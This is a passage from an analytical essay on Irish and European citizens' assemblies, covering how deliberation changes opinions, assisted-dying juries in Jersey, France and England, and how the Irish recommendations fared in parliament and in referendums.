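Other studies attribute more of the change to information than We the Citizens did. O'Malley and colleagues describe a 12-member citizens' jury that Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer reported on in 2003. The organisers questioned members again after they had received the evidence but before they began their public discussion, and most of the change in their opinions had already happened. Goodin and Niemeyer concluded that deliberation begins in people's heads. In a Danish deliberative poll on joining the euro, opinions also changed more between recruitment and the weeks after people received their briefing material than during the weekend of discussion.

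These findings may be compatible with those of the Irish pilot. The Danish participants and the jurors knew that they would soon have to discuss the subject with strangers, which gave them a strong incentive to read the papers and think about them. The people who received papers at home in the Irish pilot had no such discussion ahead of them. Private reflection might therefore account for much of the change in opinion, but only when people expect to have to explain their views.

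The Assembly could easily have tested this by giving members a short private questionnaire between the lawyers' talks and the table discussion on the Saturday in March. The answers would have shown how far the talks had changed members' opinions before the discussion began. As late as 2025, Tabero, Maier and colleagues wrote in *Exploring the Mechanisms of Deliberation and Opinion Change* that little is known about the separate effects of information, reflection and online discussion.

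Some evidence suggests that people change their opinions in response to the reasons they hear in discussion. Westwood (2015), in *The Role of Persuasion in Deliberative Opinion Change*, recorded who said what to whom in the small groups of a nationally representative event. Well-justified arguments that participants made directly to each other consistently predicted opinion change.

Goyal and colleagues looked for the same thing in a third event, held in 2021 with American colleges and universities. They used a language model to score 6,232 statements for support, justification and novelty. Each extra point of support expressed for a proposal, on a scale from 0 to 2, went with a shift of 1.6 points in its favour in the group's average opinion, on a ten-point scale. Among people who had said nothing on the topic, the shift was about 1.2 points. The relationship was stronger when speakers justified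 what they said, but whether they said anything new made no detectable difference.

The paper concludes that people take up well-reasoned arguments, but it measures justification only by whether a statement includes "examples or anecdotes". A moving personal story would therefore score well, while a logical argument without examples might not. The paper also states that its results are correlations. If the briefing material had already persuaded a group, its members would speak in favour and then report the opinion they held before the discussion.

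Group pressure can produce the same pattern. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *The law of group polarization* (2002) that discussion tends to move a group further in the direction its members already lean. People in the minority may change their views to be accepted, or everyone may hear more arguments for the side that most people already favour. If most people at a table lean one way, most of the reasons they think of will support that side, and even a member who sincerely weighs all of them will move with the majority.

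The evidence on how often discussion polarizes members is mixed. According to Goyal and colleagues, the 80 papers in a 2023 review split roughly evenly between those that found more polarization after discussion and those that found less. They also cite Robert Luskin and colleagues (2022) among studies in which disagreement sometimes grew and sometimes shrank. Critics of Sunstein point out that he drew on juries, whereas mini-publics have facilitators and balanced briefings. In a Finnish experiment on immigration, Kimmo Grönlund and colleagues put like-minded people together and found no systematic move to the extremes. Participants who initially opposed immigration became more permissive.

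The Assembly's shift does fit the outcome Sunstein describes, because a group that already favoured change came to favour it more strongly. Farrell and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the majority swayed people or whether deliberation itself has a liberalising effect. The strongest opponents held steady, which suggests that the pressure was at least bearable. But there were so few opponents that many tables probably had none on a given day.

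On the Saturday of the last weekend, 12 members voted in secret to keep the constitutional article in full, and the Chair announced the result. On the Sunday, only five told the researchers that the position should remain as it was. The others may have accepted defeat, or read the question differently now that the matter was settled. They may also have declined to answer. Eight of the 92 members who attended are missing from the Sunday figures, which would be enough to explain the whole difference.

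Opinions can change a lot even when discussion is poor. *Small Differences that Matter* (Baccaro, Bächtiger and Deville, 2014) reports an experiment in Geneva on political rights for foreigners. Some groups had to take a position at the start, some did not, and some reflected first. Opinions changed most in the groups that did not have to take a position, but those groups learned nothing measurable, their discussion was poor, and the group's influence on its members was strongest. The Assembly's opening prompts asked members for questions and experiences rather than positions. That was probably kinder to nervous members, but the Geneva result suggests that it may have left undecided members more easily swayed by the others at their table.

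### The quality and equality of the discussion

*Measuring Epistemic Deliberation on Polarized Issues* (2022) compares the Assembly's public sessions with those of the parliamentary committee that discussed abortion soon afterwards. It uses the psychological concept of cognitive complexity to measure whether speakers make many-sided arguments and accommodate other views. Assembly members showed a deeper, more complex grasp of the subject. Politicians and experts at the committee adapted to a more combative setting.

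The comparison is good evidence that the Assembly's public sessions were less adversarial, but weaker evidence that its members reasoned better, because the two groups had different jobs. An Assembly member at the microphone was usually asking a question on behalf of a table, which brings in several points of view, while a politician was often defending a known position in front of voters. The comparison also leaves out the private table discussions, where members did most of their talking.

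*Perceived discourse quality in the Irish Citizens' Assembly deliberations on abortion* (Farrell, Suiter and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of how members experienced the discussions. Less educated members were the most satisfied with their access to the conversation, and ratings of access rose over time, particularly among the anti-abortion minority. This is reassuring, because the minority's ratings should have fallen if the majority had silenced it. But the minority was so small that a couple of people could shift its average, and an unhappy member who stopped attending or changed sides would no longer have been counted in it. Ratings of access also don't show whether members influenced what others thought.

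Equality was a bigger worry at the Convention, where citizens sat with professional politicians. Over eight weekends, note-takers counted 560 contributions by citizens and 356 by politicians at the tables. Citizens therefore made 61% of the contributions while holding 67% of the seats, and politicians made 39% while holding 33%. That is about 8.5 contributions per citizen's seat and 10.8 per politician's, so politicians spoke roughly 27% more often. Farrell and colleagues describe the 61% and 39% as per capita figures, adjusted for the size of each group, but they are plain shares of the total.

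That is a noticeable gap, though hardly domination. The ticks also can't have covered every contribution, because they average little more than one per member per weekend. Each tick could stand for a word of agreement or a long speech. Citizens agreed that some participants tended to dominate in 14% of their survey responses, and politicians in 9% of theirs. The figure was higher at the weekends on the electoral system and parliamentary reform, where politicians knew most and had most to lose.

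The researchers also interviewed nine citizens near the end. One said of the politicians, "They'd say what they had to say, and then they'd shut up." A few mentioned subtler influence that a tick sheet would miss, such as a politician guiding the note-taker on how to summarise the table's discussion. In public sessions, politicians were usually the first to reach the microphone.

Farrell and colleagues suspect that the politicians swayed the Convention on electoral reform, which threatened their own seats. On that topic, five supporters of change turned against it and two opponents came to support it, a net loss of three. But on blasphemy, where politicians had no comparable interest, four supporters turned against change and one opponent came to support it, so the net loss was also three. The weekend surveys are too small to show whether politicians changed anyone's mind.

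### What members said had changed their minds

Seven Assembly members described their experience in The Irish Times' *Why did Citizens’ Assembly take liberal view on abortion?*. They were not a representative sample, and six of them had voted against keeping the Eighth Amendment unchanged. John Long, a technician from Cork, changed his opinion most clearly. Before the Assembly, he would have allowed abortion only in restricted circumstances such as rape. After hearing about the law in other countries and deciding that Ireland should follow international best practice, he voted to allow it in all circumstances up to 12 weeks.

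Three others, Mags Leamy, David Keogh and Louise Caldwell, gave nearly the same reason. They said Irish women were already having abortions in Britain, so the ban did not prevent abortion and mostly affected where it took place. This is a serious argument about what the law achieved, and it could understandably move someone in the middle, but it has little bearing on the moral status of the foetus. The three accounts may be similar because a good argument convinced each person separately, or because Assembly members had settled on a shared way of explaining their conclusions.

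Caldwell also said it was very hard to listen to the women's stories and "not have a more compassionate view". Noreen O'Flynn said facts influenced her more than emotive arguments, and Paula Geraghty found non-partisan experts more persuasive than campaigners. In the published interviews, none of the seven credits an argument that another member made in a table discussion. People are often poor judges of what changed their minds, and a reporter chose the quotations. Even so, these accounts count somewhat against the claim from We the Citizens that discussion matters more than information.

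Of the 72 members who wrote reflections for the Assembly's final report, The Irish Times counted two who openly opposed abortion. One complained of a "complete lack of empathy for the unborn child" and said that nobody had mentioned the consequences for it. Two ethicists and eight campaign groups had argued the anti-abortion case during the programme, so this can't be literally true, but it may well accurately describe what this member heard from the other members.

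## Whether separate assemblies reach the same moral judgement

The Assembly considered abortion only once, so nobody knows how a different 99 people would have voted after hearing other witnesses. Because there is no agreed answer to check the verdict against, one of the few available tests is to recruit and brief a second group separately and see whether it agrees with the first. If the groups disagree, at least one verdict probably depended on something other than the merits of the case. Agreement may mean that the method gives consistent results, but both groups could still be wrong.

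Assisted dying is a good subject for this comparison because panels in Jersey, France and England all considered it between 2021 and 2024. The term covers both assisted suicide, in which a doctor prescribes lethal drugs for the patient to take, and euthanasia, in which the doctor administers them. All three panels supported a change in the law by similar majorities. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because most members in Jersey and England already favoured assisted dying before they heard any witnesses.

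### Three panels on assisted dying

The health minister of Jersey, an island in the English Channel with its own parliament, commissioned the Jersey Assisted Dying Citizens' Jury, a group of 23 residents, to consider whether the island should permit assisted dying and, if so, in which circumstances. According to the jury's final report, *Should assisted dying be permitted in Jersey* (2021), members met online for almost 25 hours, over ten sessions between March and May 2021. They heard from lawyers, doctors, religious speakers, campaigners on both sides and people with personal experience, and they studied the law in North America and Europe. In a first vote, 74% supported assisted dying in principle. Members then voted on the details, and 78% supported the resulting package.

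In France, Prime Minister Élisabeth Borne put a broader question to 184 randomly selected people, asking whether the framework for end-of-life care suited the different situations that arise or needed changes. The Economic, Social and Environmental Council (CESE), a state advisory body, hosted the convention. According to CESE's *Convention citoyenne sur la fin de vie*, members worked for 27 days between December 2022 and April 2023 and questioned nearly 60 experts and public figures. Of the members, 76% wanted to open access to assisted dying and 23% did not.

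The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent body that advises on ethical issues in medicine, commissioned the English jury without government backing. A charity funded it, and the Council took no position of its own. *Exploring public views on assisted dying in England* (Hopkins, Ingram and colleagues, 2025) reports that 30 people spent 24 hours on the subject over eight weeks in 2024. They heard 20 presentations, watched five films about personal experience and read papers from campaign groups. The main question was "Should the law in England be changed to permit assisted dying?" Of the 28 members who voted on the last day, 20 said yes, seven said no and one was undecided.

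The final majorities were 78%, 76% and 71%. These figures are close, but the two juries were too small to make them precise. If they were simple random samples, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between Jersey and England would run from a majority about 17 points larger in England to one about 31 points larger in Jersey. Two larger panels might have differed much more.

### The same answer with different conditions

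The panels agreed less about who should be eligible and how.

| | Jersey | France | England |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who suffer unbearably but are not dying | 16 of 23 members would accept either terminal illness or unbearable suffering | Members stressed incurable illness and suffering more than closeness to death | Most members preferred to limit access to terminal conditions |
| Mental illness | A majority rejected suffering caused by a mental condition as a ground | Psychological suffering was among the priority criteria | Most members who discussed it were against including it |
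| People under 18 | Divided | Divided | Divided |
| Method | 13 of 20 chose both assisted suicide and euthanasia | 40% wanted a free choice between the two, 28% wanted euthanasia only as an exception | Many members supported both |

The first row matters most because it shows that the juries disagreed about one of the hardest moral questions in assisted dying, even though both said yes to it. Someone with multiple sclerosis may live for years in a state they find intolerable. The Jersey jury would have let that person ask for help to die, but most of the English jury would not. English members who wanted the narrower rule said that nobody can measure another person's suffering, and that a law based on it would keep expanding.

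This disagreement is hard to measure because the organisers counted votes differently. Each Jersey member chose one of three options. In England, each member had five votes to spread across a long list of things a new law should include, and could put several on the same item. The item on terminal conditions received 22 votes and the one on intolerable physical suffering received nine. Five people could have cast all 22, and two could have cast all nine. The totals show what members thought most important to include, not how many of them would have accepted each rule. Hopkins and colleagues' summary says that the jury did not want assisted dying in any other circumstances, which is a stronger claim than this vote supports.

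Jersey's published recommendation to limit assisted dying to people aged 18 or over also sounds more settled than the votes behind it. Only nine of the 21 members who answered the question on age chose that limit. The other 12 wanted some access for younger people, six with restrictions and six without. When the organisers included second preferences, adults only and no age limit nearly tied. The summary that most politicians would read omits the report's caveat that the result was "not definitive".

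The French convention handled disagreement more openly. Lê Quan Phong (2024), in *Des délibérations pour décider ou pour représenter la diversité des opinions*, distinguishes between using such a body to make a collective decision and using it to map the range of opinions people hold after an informed debate. The French members did some of both. They announced a majority for assisted dying, but also divided into groups by opinion, wrote out each group's reasoning and voted on 19 models of access.

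In CESE's *Synthèse de la Convention citoyenne sur la fin de vie* (2023), the "majority position" is that France needs both assisted suicide and euthanasia. It combines the 39.9% who would let patients choose freely between them with the 28.2% who would allow euthanasia only as an exception, so neither version had a majority on its own. Under the first, a patient who could swallow the drugs unaided could still ask a doctor to give an injection. Under the second, such a patient would normally have to take the drugs themselves, partly because members wanted to limit the involvement of medical staff.

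A "no" vote also meant something different in France than in Jersey or England, because the existing law was different. Since 2016, French doctors have been able to keep some dying patients deeply sedated until death. Many opponents of assisted dying argued that few people knew about this law, that hospitals rarely applied it, and that France should use it fully before going further.

The panels came closest to unanimity on care for the dying. In France, 97% of members wanted to improve it, and the English jury unanimously called for investment in palliative care, which relieves pain and distress in people with serious illness. But discussion may have had little to do with this agreement, since 79% of the English public also wanted more money for palliative care in a separate survey for the Nuffield Council. (The report's executive summary gives 97%, probably a transposition of the digits.)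 More funding is easy to support when nobody has to say which other service should lose the money.

Members in all three places also gave similar reasons. Supporters talked about choice and about suffering that medicine cannot relieve, and opponents worried about pressure on vulnerable people. English survey respondents who supported a change gave much the same reasons as the supporters without attending any sessions, so the similarity may be only weak evidence that separate groups found the same considerations persuasive.

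### How often two panels would agree without any discussion

Suppose 70% of a population already supports a change in the law. An organiser draws 25 people at random, and they vote without hearing any evidence. The chance that a majority (at least 13) votes for the change is about 98%, which is the sum of C(25, *k*) × 0.7^*k* × 0.3^(25−*k*) for every *k* from 13 to 25. Two separate panels would both vote for the change about 97% of the time (0.9825 × 0.9825).

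The result depends heavily on how divided the public is.

| Public support for the change | Chance that one panel of 25 supports it | Chance that two panels both support it | Chance that two panels reach the same answer, whichever it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 55% | 69% | 48% | 58% |
| 60% | 85% | 72% | 74% |
| 70% | 98% | 97% | 97% |

The last row is close to the English situation. In the Nuffield Council's first survey, 69% of the public agreed that assisted dying should be legal. Two panels are certain to agree if careful discussion always leads a panel to the same answer, but they will still agree 97% of the time if discussion has no effect. Their agreement should therefore raise the odds that discussion always leads to the same answer by a factor of only about 1.04 (1 divided by 0.97).

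If the public were evenly divided, agreement between two panels would double the odds that they had used the evidence, because two panels that ignored it would agree only half the time. Agreement among four panels would multiply those odds by eight.

These figures assume that everyone is equally likely to take part. Suppose the public is evenly divided, but supporters of a change are more willing to join and make up 60% of those who accept. Two panels would then both support the change 72% of the time, even without any discussion. Holding more panels recruited in the same way would not remove this bias.

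Jersey's figures show how large such a bias can be. The organisers sent invitations to 4,600 addresses, and 477 people volunteered. Of these volunteers, 92% thought Jersey should definitely or probably permit assisted dying, compared with the organisers' benchmark of 79% for the whole population. If that benchmark was right, opponents volunteered only about a third as often as supporters. A disparity of about that size could explain the shortage of opponents in the Irish Assembly. But some of the gap in Jersey could be due to the benchmark, which came from a 2017 survey of Britain, not Jersey.

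The organisers in Jersey and England, unlike those in Ireland, selected members partly by their existing opinions. This was good practice, and it gave Jersey four opponents instead of the roughly two expected from a random draw of the volunteers. But it also meant that each jury was almost certain to start with a majority in favour. The Jersey jury began with 19 supporters and four opponents, so at least eight supporters would have had to change sides to produce a majority against.

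### Members' opinions before and after

If the final votes mostly repeat members' initial views, it is more useful to compare how far their opinions moved. The English organisers recorded members' views at the start. The table covers the 28 people who voted at the end.

| View of assisted dying | At the start | Final vote |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly in favour | 10 | 16 |
| Mildly in favour | 7 | 4 |
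| Neutral, undecided or don't know | 6 | 1 |
| Mildly against | 3 | 5 |
| Strongly against | 2 | 2 |

Support rose from 17 to 20 jurors and opposition from five to seven, leaving almost no one in the middle. Among jurors who took a side, the share in favour fell from 77% (17 of 22) to 74% (20 of 27). After 24 hours of evidence and discussion, the jury was split much as before, and the final 71% of all jurors in favour was almost the same as the 69% and 70% in the two surveys of the general public.

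The number of strong supporters of assisted dying on the jury rose from ten to 16, so the average view moved slightly further in favour. This could be a mild case of group polarization, or members may have become more confident because they now understood the subject. They were also asked slightly different questions, first whether assisted dying should be legal and then whether the law should change.

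Some members said they had changed their minds several times. The table can't show this, because it contains only totals. Hopkins and colleagues think it would have been impossible to track when people changed their minds. Tracking every change during a workshop may have been, but an anonymous code on each member's first and last forms would have shown how many ended up on a different side.

In Jersey, 19 of the 23 members were in favour when the organisers recruited them. The later percentages correspond to about 17 supporters in the vote on principle and 18 in the final vote. The wording again varied, and a member could support assisted dying in principle but dislike the package, or the reverse. In the final evaluation, which 18 members completed, the statement that they had learned a lot scored the maximum of 5, and the statement that their views had changed scored 2.95. Members can reasonably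 learn a great deal without changing sides, but their vote then gives outsiders little information that a survey would not.

One Jersey member wrote more angrily that "clearly this is a pro jury from the start" and that very little debate had taken place. FATE's *Assisted dying law change backed by ‘citizens’ jury’* quotes a similar complaint about the English jury from Gordon Macdonald of Care Not Killing, a group that opposes assisted dying. He said that members of a court jury must have no strong views about the case, and that the English jury seemed to fail that test.

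The comparison with a court is poor because a court's jury decides what happened, not what the law should allow, and so can leave out people with strong opinions. The English organisers would have had to exclude 12 of the 28 voters to meet Macdonald's standard, and the rest would not have resembled the public. But his complaint does identify a real limit, since a panel that mirrors public opinion at the start will usually produce the majority one would predict from public opinion. Danielle Hamm, the Nuffield Council's director, replied that the jury had allowed people to consider the issue in depth and had explored their reasons. This defends the jury well as research into why people hold their views, but it doesn't make the vote independent evidence that those views are right.

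The first available French vote took place on 19 February 2023, after nearly three months of debate, so it can't show what members thought in December. Members supported access to assisted dying by 75% to 19%, according to *La convention citoyenne favorable à une aide active à mourir*, a report in the medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin. By the final vote, support had barely changed, at 76%, while opposition had reached 23%. As in England, the people who had not taken a side did not simply join the majority. But only 167 of the 184 members attended the February weekend, according to the same newspaper's *Fin de vie*, so attendance could account for some of the change.

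None of these panels moved as sharply as the Irish Assembly, though there are too few cases to tell why.

### Shared recruiters, witnesses and sponsors

If two panels rely on the same people for recruitment and evidence, any bias those people introduce will appear in both. The juries in Jersey and England relied on several of the same people. The Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that runs civic lotteries, recruited both juries. Suzanne Ost and Alexandra Mullock, two academic lawyers, sat with both juries to answer questions and explain the evidence. Richard Huxtable and Emily Jackson served on both groups that checked the content for balance.

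Five of the English jury's 19 other listed witnesses had also spoken in Jersey. They included David Albert Jones, director of a Catholic bioethics centre, and Macdonald, who put the case against assisted dying to both juries. The campaign groups Dignity in Dying and Humanists UK also supplied speakers to both. This overlap does not show that either programme favoured one side. Few people in Britain specialise in the ethics and law of assisted dying, so an organiser who avoided everyone the last jury had heard might end up with worse witnesses. But if Ost or Mullock had unintentionally explained some point misleadingly, both juries could have made the same mistake.

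The French convention is the more useful comparison because it took place in a different country under a different organiser. Its question did not mention assisted dying either, so a leading question cannot easily explain why all three panels reached the same general answer. However, a few months before the convention, the national ethics committee had published a report that favoured a cautious change in the law and called for a citizens' convention. *Fin de vie* (2022), by the French think tank Terra Nova, asked whether that report had already set the framework for the members' discussion by more or less ruling out anything beyond assisted suicide. The convention went on to support euthanasia as well, so if the report did set limits, the members went beyond them.

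The choice of subjects for panels is also a problem. Jersey's minister acted after 1,861 people signed a petition for assisted dying, and after surveys and a public meeting showed some support. Within about six months of the jury's last session, the States Assembly had backed the principle by 36 votes to 10, according to Dignity in Dying's *Jersey becomes first British parliament to approve assisted dying* (2021). The English jury finished in June 2024, and a bill to allow assisted dying passed its first main vote in the House of Commons that November by a majority of 55. The juries may have helped, but politicians were already giving the subject serious attention.

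Anyone who counts assemblies' favourable verdicts on assisted dying has to consider where governments chose to hold them, even if every assembly was scrupulously run. For example, ten countries might discuss a reform that has majority support in five of them. Those five governments commission assemblies, while the other five don't because they expect a hostile public. If all five assemblies approve the reform, a later review could accurately report that every assembly ever held on the subject reached the same conclusion, but this would mostly reflect which governments had commissioned one.

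### Better tests of agreement

A more informative repetition would use a question on which the public is divided or has barely formed a view. Human genome editing (changing a person's or an embryo's DNA) is a plausible candidate, and citizens' juries in Australia and the United Kingdom have considered it. However, the British organisers recruited people with personal experience of genetic conditions. Agreement between their jury and a general panel would be interesting because the members' experience differs so much, but disagreement would be hard to interpret. It could mean that juries are unreliable, or that people with this experience know something the others don't.

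A group's movement against its initial majority would also be revealing, since neither the initial balance of opinion nor ordinary group polarization would predict it. The initial opponents of immigration in the Finnish experiment moved this way. If several separately organised panels all moved against their initial majorities in the same direction, the result would be much harder to attribute to who attended. The organisers would still need a control group to check whether the news had changed opinion outside the panels too.

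Of the studies already described, the Finnish mini-public on COVID-19 restrictions comes closest to a controlled repetition. Its two groups shifted by similar amounts, which suggests that the result did not depend much on which group a person joined. But the same team ran both groups with the same experts, so the comparison does not show what other organisers would have found.

Ireland's organisers could have run a stronger test by splitting the assembly's 99 members into four panels of about 25, each with its own facilitators. Two separate teams could each have written the briefings and chosen the witnesses for two panels. If all four panels had voted on the same options, a difference between the teams' panels would have pointed to the briefings, and a difference between panels with the same team would have pointed to the members or to chance. The organisers would first have needed to correct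 the shortage of people who wanted to keep the Eighth Amendment, because four panels recruited in the same way would all have shared it.

Using four separate panels would have cost more and required witnesses to appear several times. It might also have given the government four different answers. A minister who wants a clear recommendation has little reason to fund that, although a split result would have been a useful warning against putting too much weight on any single panel's vote.

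## From recommendation to law: parliament, delay and referendum

The recommendations of the Convention and the Assembly had no legal force. An amendment to the Irish constitution must pass both Houses of the Oireachtas and then win a simple majority in a referendum. The government usually controls the first step, and it had promised only to respond to the recommendations. Ministers could accept or rewrite a recommendation, but they let most of them lapse.

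### From the members' vote to the new law

Same-sex marriage took about 25 months to get from the Convention's vote to a referendum. Abortion took 13 months, even though a special parliamentary committee also considered it. The times in brackets count from the previous stage.

| Stage | Same-sex marriage | Abortion |
|---|---|---|
| Members vote | 14 April 2013 | 22 and 23 April 2017 |
| Report appears | 2 July 2013 (11 weeks) | 29 June 2017 (10 weeks) |
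| Special committee reports | No equivalent stage | 20 December 2017 (6 months) |
| Government agrees to a referendum | November 2013 (4 months) | January 2018 (1 month) |
| Parliament passes the amendment bill | March 2015 (16 months) | March 2018 (2 months) |
| Referendum | 22 May 2015 (2 months) | 25 May 2018 (2 months) |
| Parliament passes the new law | October 2015 (5 months) | December 2018 (7 months) |

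The government could easily have dropped the recommendation on same-sex marriage. In *Understanding the 2015 Marriage Referendum in Ireland*, Elkink, Farrell and colleagues (2015) point out that the coalition's programme did not promise a referendum. Enda Kenny, the prime minister, was socially conservative and had avoided giving an opinion. Elkink and colleagues think the size of the Convention's majority and the press interest "somewhat forced the hand" of Kenny, who soon endorsed the recommendation. This is plausible, but Labour, his coalition partner, had campaigned for same-sex marriage and would presumably have kept pressing for it anyway.

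The government could also have tried to legislate without a referendum, because the constitution did not define marriage as between a man and a woman. According to Elkink and colleagues, ministers probably feared that the Supreme Court would strike such a law down and force a referendum anyway.

The long wait for a bill gave parliament time to pass a separate law on parentage and guardianship, which the Convention had also asked for, shortly before the vote. The amendment was directive, as the Convention had preferred, so parliament effectively had to change the marriage law to match. The new clause says that two people "may" marry "without distinction as to their sex", but this "may" gives permission to couples, not to parliament.

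Abortion changed more along the way. Parliament set up its committee on 4 April 2017, according to the Oireachtas' *Committee on the Eighth Amendment of the Constitution (32nd Dáil)* (2017), more than two weeks before Assembly members had voted on anything. The Journal reported that its 22 members of parliament questioned witnesses from September to December. Their conclusions, summarised in the Oireachtas' *Article 40.3.3 should be repealed simpliciter* (2017), differed from the Assembly's in several ways:

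- The committee wanted to repeal the clause and put nothing in its place, which Assembly members had narrowly rejected.
- It proposed a 12-week limit for abortion without restriction as to reasons. Hot Press (2017) gives the vote as 12 to five. About half of the Assembly members who supported abortion on this basis had wanted a later limit or none.
- It rejected abortion for a significant foetal abnormality that was unlikely to be fatal, although most Assembly members had supported it.

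The Attorney General then advised the government to state in the constitution that parliament could legislate on abortion. This brought the amendment back towards the Assembly's version, but the final text, "Provision may be made by law for the regulation of termination of pregnancy", leaves out the rights of the unborn and of the pregnant woman, which the members had included. The omission may not have mattered much in practice, because parliament could still protect those rights in legislation.

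After the referendum, parliament could in theory have passed a much narrower law, or none. The government had made this difficult by publishing a draft before the campaign, so voters knew fairly well what law a yes vote would lead to.

The members also had no control over the campaigns. In 2015 the Yes side canvassed door to door, which is unusual in an Irish referendum, and newspapers reported 60,000 new registrations. Turnout was 60.5%, compared with an average of 52%. Elkink and colleagues found that canvassing by the two sides had more effect on whether people voted than on how they voted.

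### How the members' votes compare with the referendums

| Subject | Vote in the Convention or the Assembly | Referendum |
|---|---|---|
| Same-sex marriage | 79% in favour | 62% in favour |
| Lowering the minimum age for a president from 35 to 21 | 50% in favour, 47% against | 27% in favour |
| Abortion | 87% against keeping the clause in full, 64% for abortion without restriction as to reasons | 66.4% for replacing the clause with a power to legislate |
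| Blasphemy | 61% against keeping the offence as it was, 38% for removing it altogether | 65% for removing it |

Members and voters answered roughly the same question only in the first two rows. Members were more favourable than voters by 17 points on marriage and 23 points on the president's age. On blasphemy, most Convention members had wanted to replace the offence with a ban on inciting religious hatred, but the government asked voters only whether to remove it.

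People usually cite the match on abortion. Just after the vote, *The Citizens' Assembly* in The Irish Times described the members as "uncannily" representative of the country and wrongly applied the 12-week limit to all of the 64%. Saintraint and Suiter, in *Strategic Motivations and Normative Objectives*, describe the 64% as support for repeal, although members had voted against plain repeal.

Someone who wanted abortion to be legal only after rape would have answered "never" to the Assembly's question about abortion without restriction. In the referendum, the same person might well have voted yes, because the only alternative was to keep the existing ban. Someone who wanted abortion to be legal up to 22 weeks would have counted towards both percentages without getting the law they preferred.

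Even if the questions had been the same, a match this close would have taken some luck. Suppose the Assembly had been a simple random sample of 90 people from a country where 66.4% were in favour. The standard error would be √(0.664 × 0.336/90), or about 5 points, so the sample would fall within 2.4 points of the true figure only a little over a third of the time. The real Assembly also started with too few opponents of change.

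Polls had already indicated the same result, with support for change averaging about 65%. A pollster could therefore have predicted the referendum about as well as the Assembly did, without having to brief members or pay for their accommodation.

The polls were a poorer guide to how far voters would go. According to *Deliberation in Constitutional Amendment* (Doyle and Walsh, 2020), large majorities opposed abortion on request when the Assembly began its work. Voters implicitly approved it some 18 months later. That shift is stronger evidence of the Assembly's importance than the similarity of the two percentages. But if the Assembly helped shape the proposal and make it respectable, the referendum was not an independent check on the members' judgement.

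### The vote on the president's age

On the day Irish voters approved same-sex marriage, 73% rejected a lower age limit for presidential candidates. Parliament had asked the Convention whether to shorten the president's term from seven years to five. Members said no, then proposed the age change themselves and approved it by 50% to 47%.

The comparison is useful because the same Convention had recommended both changes and the same people voted on both. Its endorsement wasn't enough to carry a proposal that few people had asked for. In the Convention's defence, it had barely endorsed this one. Doyle and Walsh find it somewhat surprising that the government put the proposal to a vote at all, and suggest that holding the vote alongside the marriage referendum made it politically easier.

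Accounts of the Convention often leave out the defeat. Carnegie UK's *Citizens’ Assembly of Ireland*, a short case study from 2026, mentions that voters decided on two of the Convention's recommendations in May 2015 but gives only the result on marriage.

### The family and care votes of March 2024

The constitution says that the state should try to ensure that economic necessity does not force mothers to work "to the neglect of their duties in the home". In 2013, 88% of Convention members wanted to change this clause, and most of them preferred rewriting it to deleting it. Nearly all wanted gender-neutral wording, and 62% wanted the clause to cover carers outside the home.

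In 2018 the government proposed deleting the clause. The government had no majority in parliament, and the plan stalled when a committee insisted on examining it. In 2019 parliament handed the subject to a new citizens' assembly on gender equality, which reported in 2021. The referendums took place on 8 March 2024, about eleven years after the Convention had discussed the subject. Voters rejected an amendment on the family by 67.7% to 32.3% and one on care by 73.9% to 26.1%, on a turnout of 44.4%.

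The government's wording on care was weaker than the assembly's recommendation. The assembly had wanted to oblige the state to take reasonable measures to support care in the home and the wider community. Under the amendment, the state would only "strive" to support care, and only care between family members. This was also much weaker than the Convention had wanted. Its members had rated how strong a duty they wanted from 1 ("endeavour to support") to 5 ("shall support"), and only about a quarter chose 1 or 2.

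The assembly had asked for protection of the family not to be limited to families based on marriage. The government proposed to extend it to "other durable relationships", a phrase the constitution did not define. The assembly had also recommended an explicit reference to gender equality and non-discrimination, but the government did not put this to voters.

Supporters of assemblies can argue that voters rejected the government's text, not the assembly's. This defence is reasonable for the care amendment, which some campaigners for disabled people and carers opposed because it promised too little. But other voters might have rejected a firmer duty because of its cost. The government's text on the family was closer to what the assembly had wanted, and it still lost by about two to one. Nobody tested the assembly's wording, so it's impossible to say whether it would have done better.

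The largest parties backed both amendments, which also had the assembly's support. A similar combination had worked on marriage and abortion but failed here, so agreement between an assembly and the main parties does not guarantee public support.

### Three amendments from 28 recommendations

Oran Doyle and Rachael Walsh, the constitutional lawyers who had advised the Assembly on its ballots, argue that scholars have based large claims about assemblies on two famous successes. They found that the Convention and the Assembly had made 28 recommendations that would have needed a constitutional amendment, and that voters had approved three of them by 2020.

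| | Recommendations | Put to a referendum | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Convention | 20 | 3 (marriage, blasphemy, the president's age) | 2 |
| The Assembly | 8 | 1 (abortion) | 1 |
| Total | 28 | 4 | 3 |

The government had not responded to the Assembly's other seven. Members spent a weekend writing the recommendations on fixed-term parliaments, for example, and ministers never said what was wrong with them. According to the Citizens' Assembly website, both government and parliament still undertake to respond publicly.

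The 28 recommendations varied in importance. One would have mentioned the speaker of the lower house in the constitution, and giving it the same weight as same-sex marriage makes the record look worse than it is. But some major proposals also failed. The Convention voted by 85% to strengthen economic and social rights, such as the right to housing. The government objected to the cost and to giving judges power over spending, and proposed sending the report to a committee. Parliament sent it to one in 2017, but the committee held no hearings.

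Doyle and Walsh think recommendations succeeded when people were already arguing about the subject and the change suited the government. Ministers disliked new spending, untested wording and anything that reduced their majority's power. The abortion and blasphemy amendments gave parliament more freedom. Both bodies recommended letting citizens start referendums, which would have reduced parliament's freedom, and neither recommendation was adopted.

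The first part of this explanation fits the count well. In a footnote, Doyle and Walsh list seven recommendations on already disputed subjects, and all three successes are among them. If earlier disagreement had made no difference, the chance of this would be C(7, 3)/C(28, 3), or about 1%. But they already knew the results when they drew up the list, and the recommendations were hardly independent of each other, so the figure is weak evidence.

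If their explanation is right, the Convention may have contributed little to the success of same-sex marriage. Britain's parliament legalised it for England and Wales in 2013 and the American Supreme Court did so nationwide in 2015, so Irish opinion might have changed without the Convention. Doyle and Walsh say it is hard to tell whether the Convention persuaded people or merely gave them time to change their minds.

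The later article *Constitutional amendment and public will formation* (2022) gives the Assembly more credit. It argues that the Assembly helped to build support for abortion on request in the first 12 weeks and made it easier for politicians to agree on an amendment. It also questions whether this influence was legitimate, because the Assembly was not representative enough. Together, these claims are awkward for the Assembly's admirers, because an unrepresentative body does more harm as its influence grows.

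### What politicians gained

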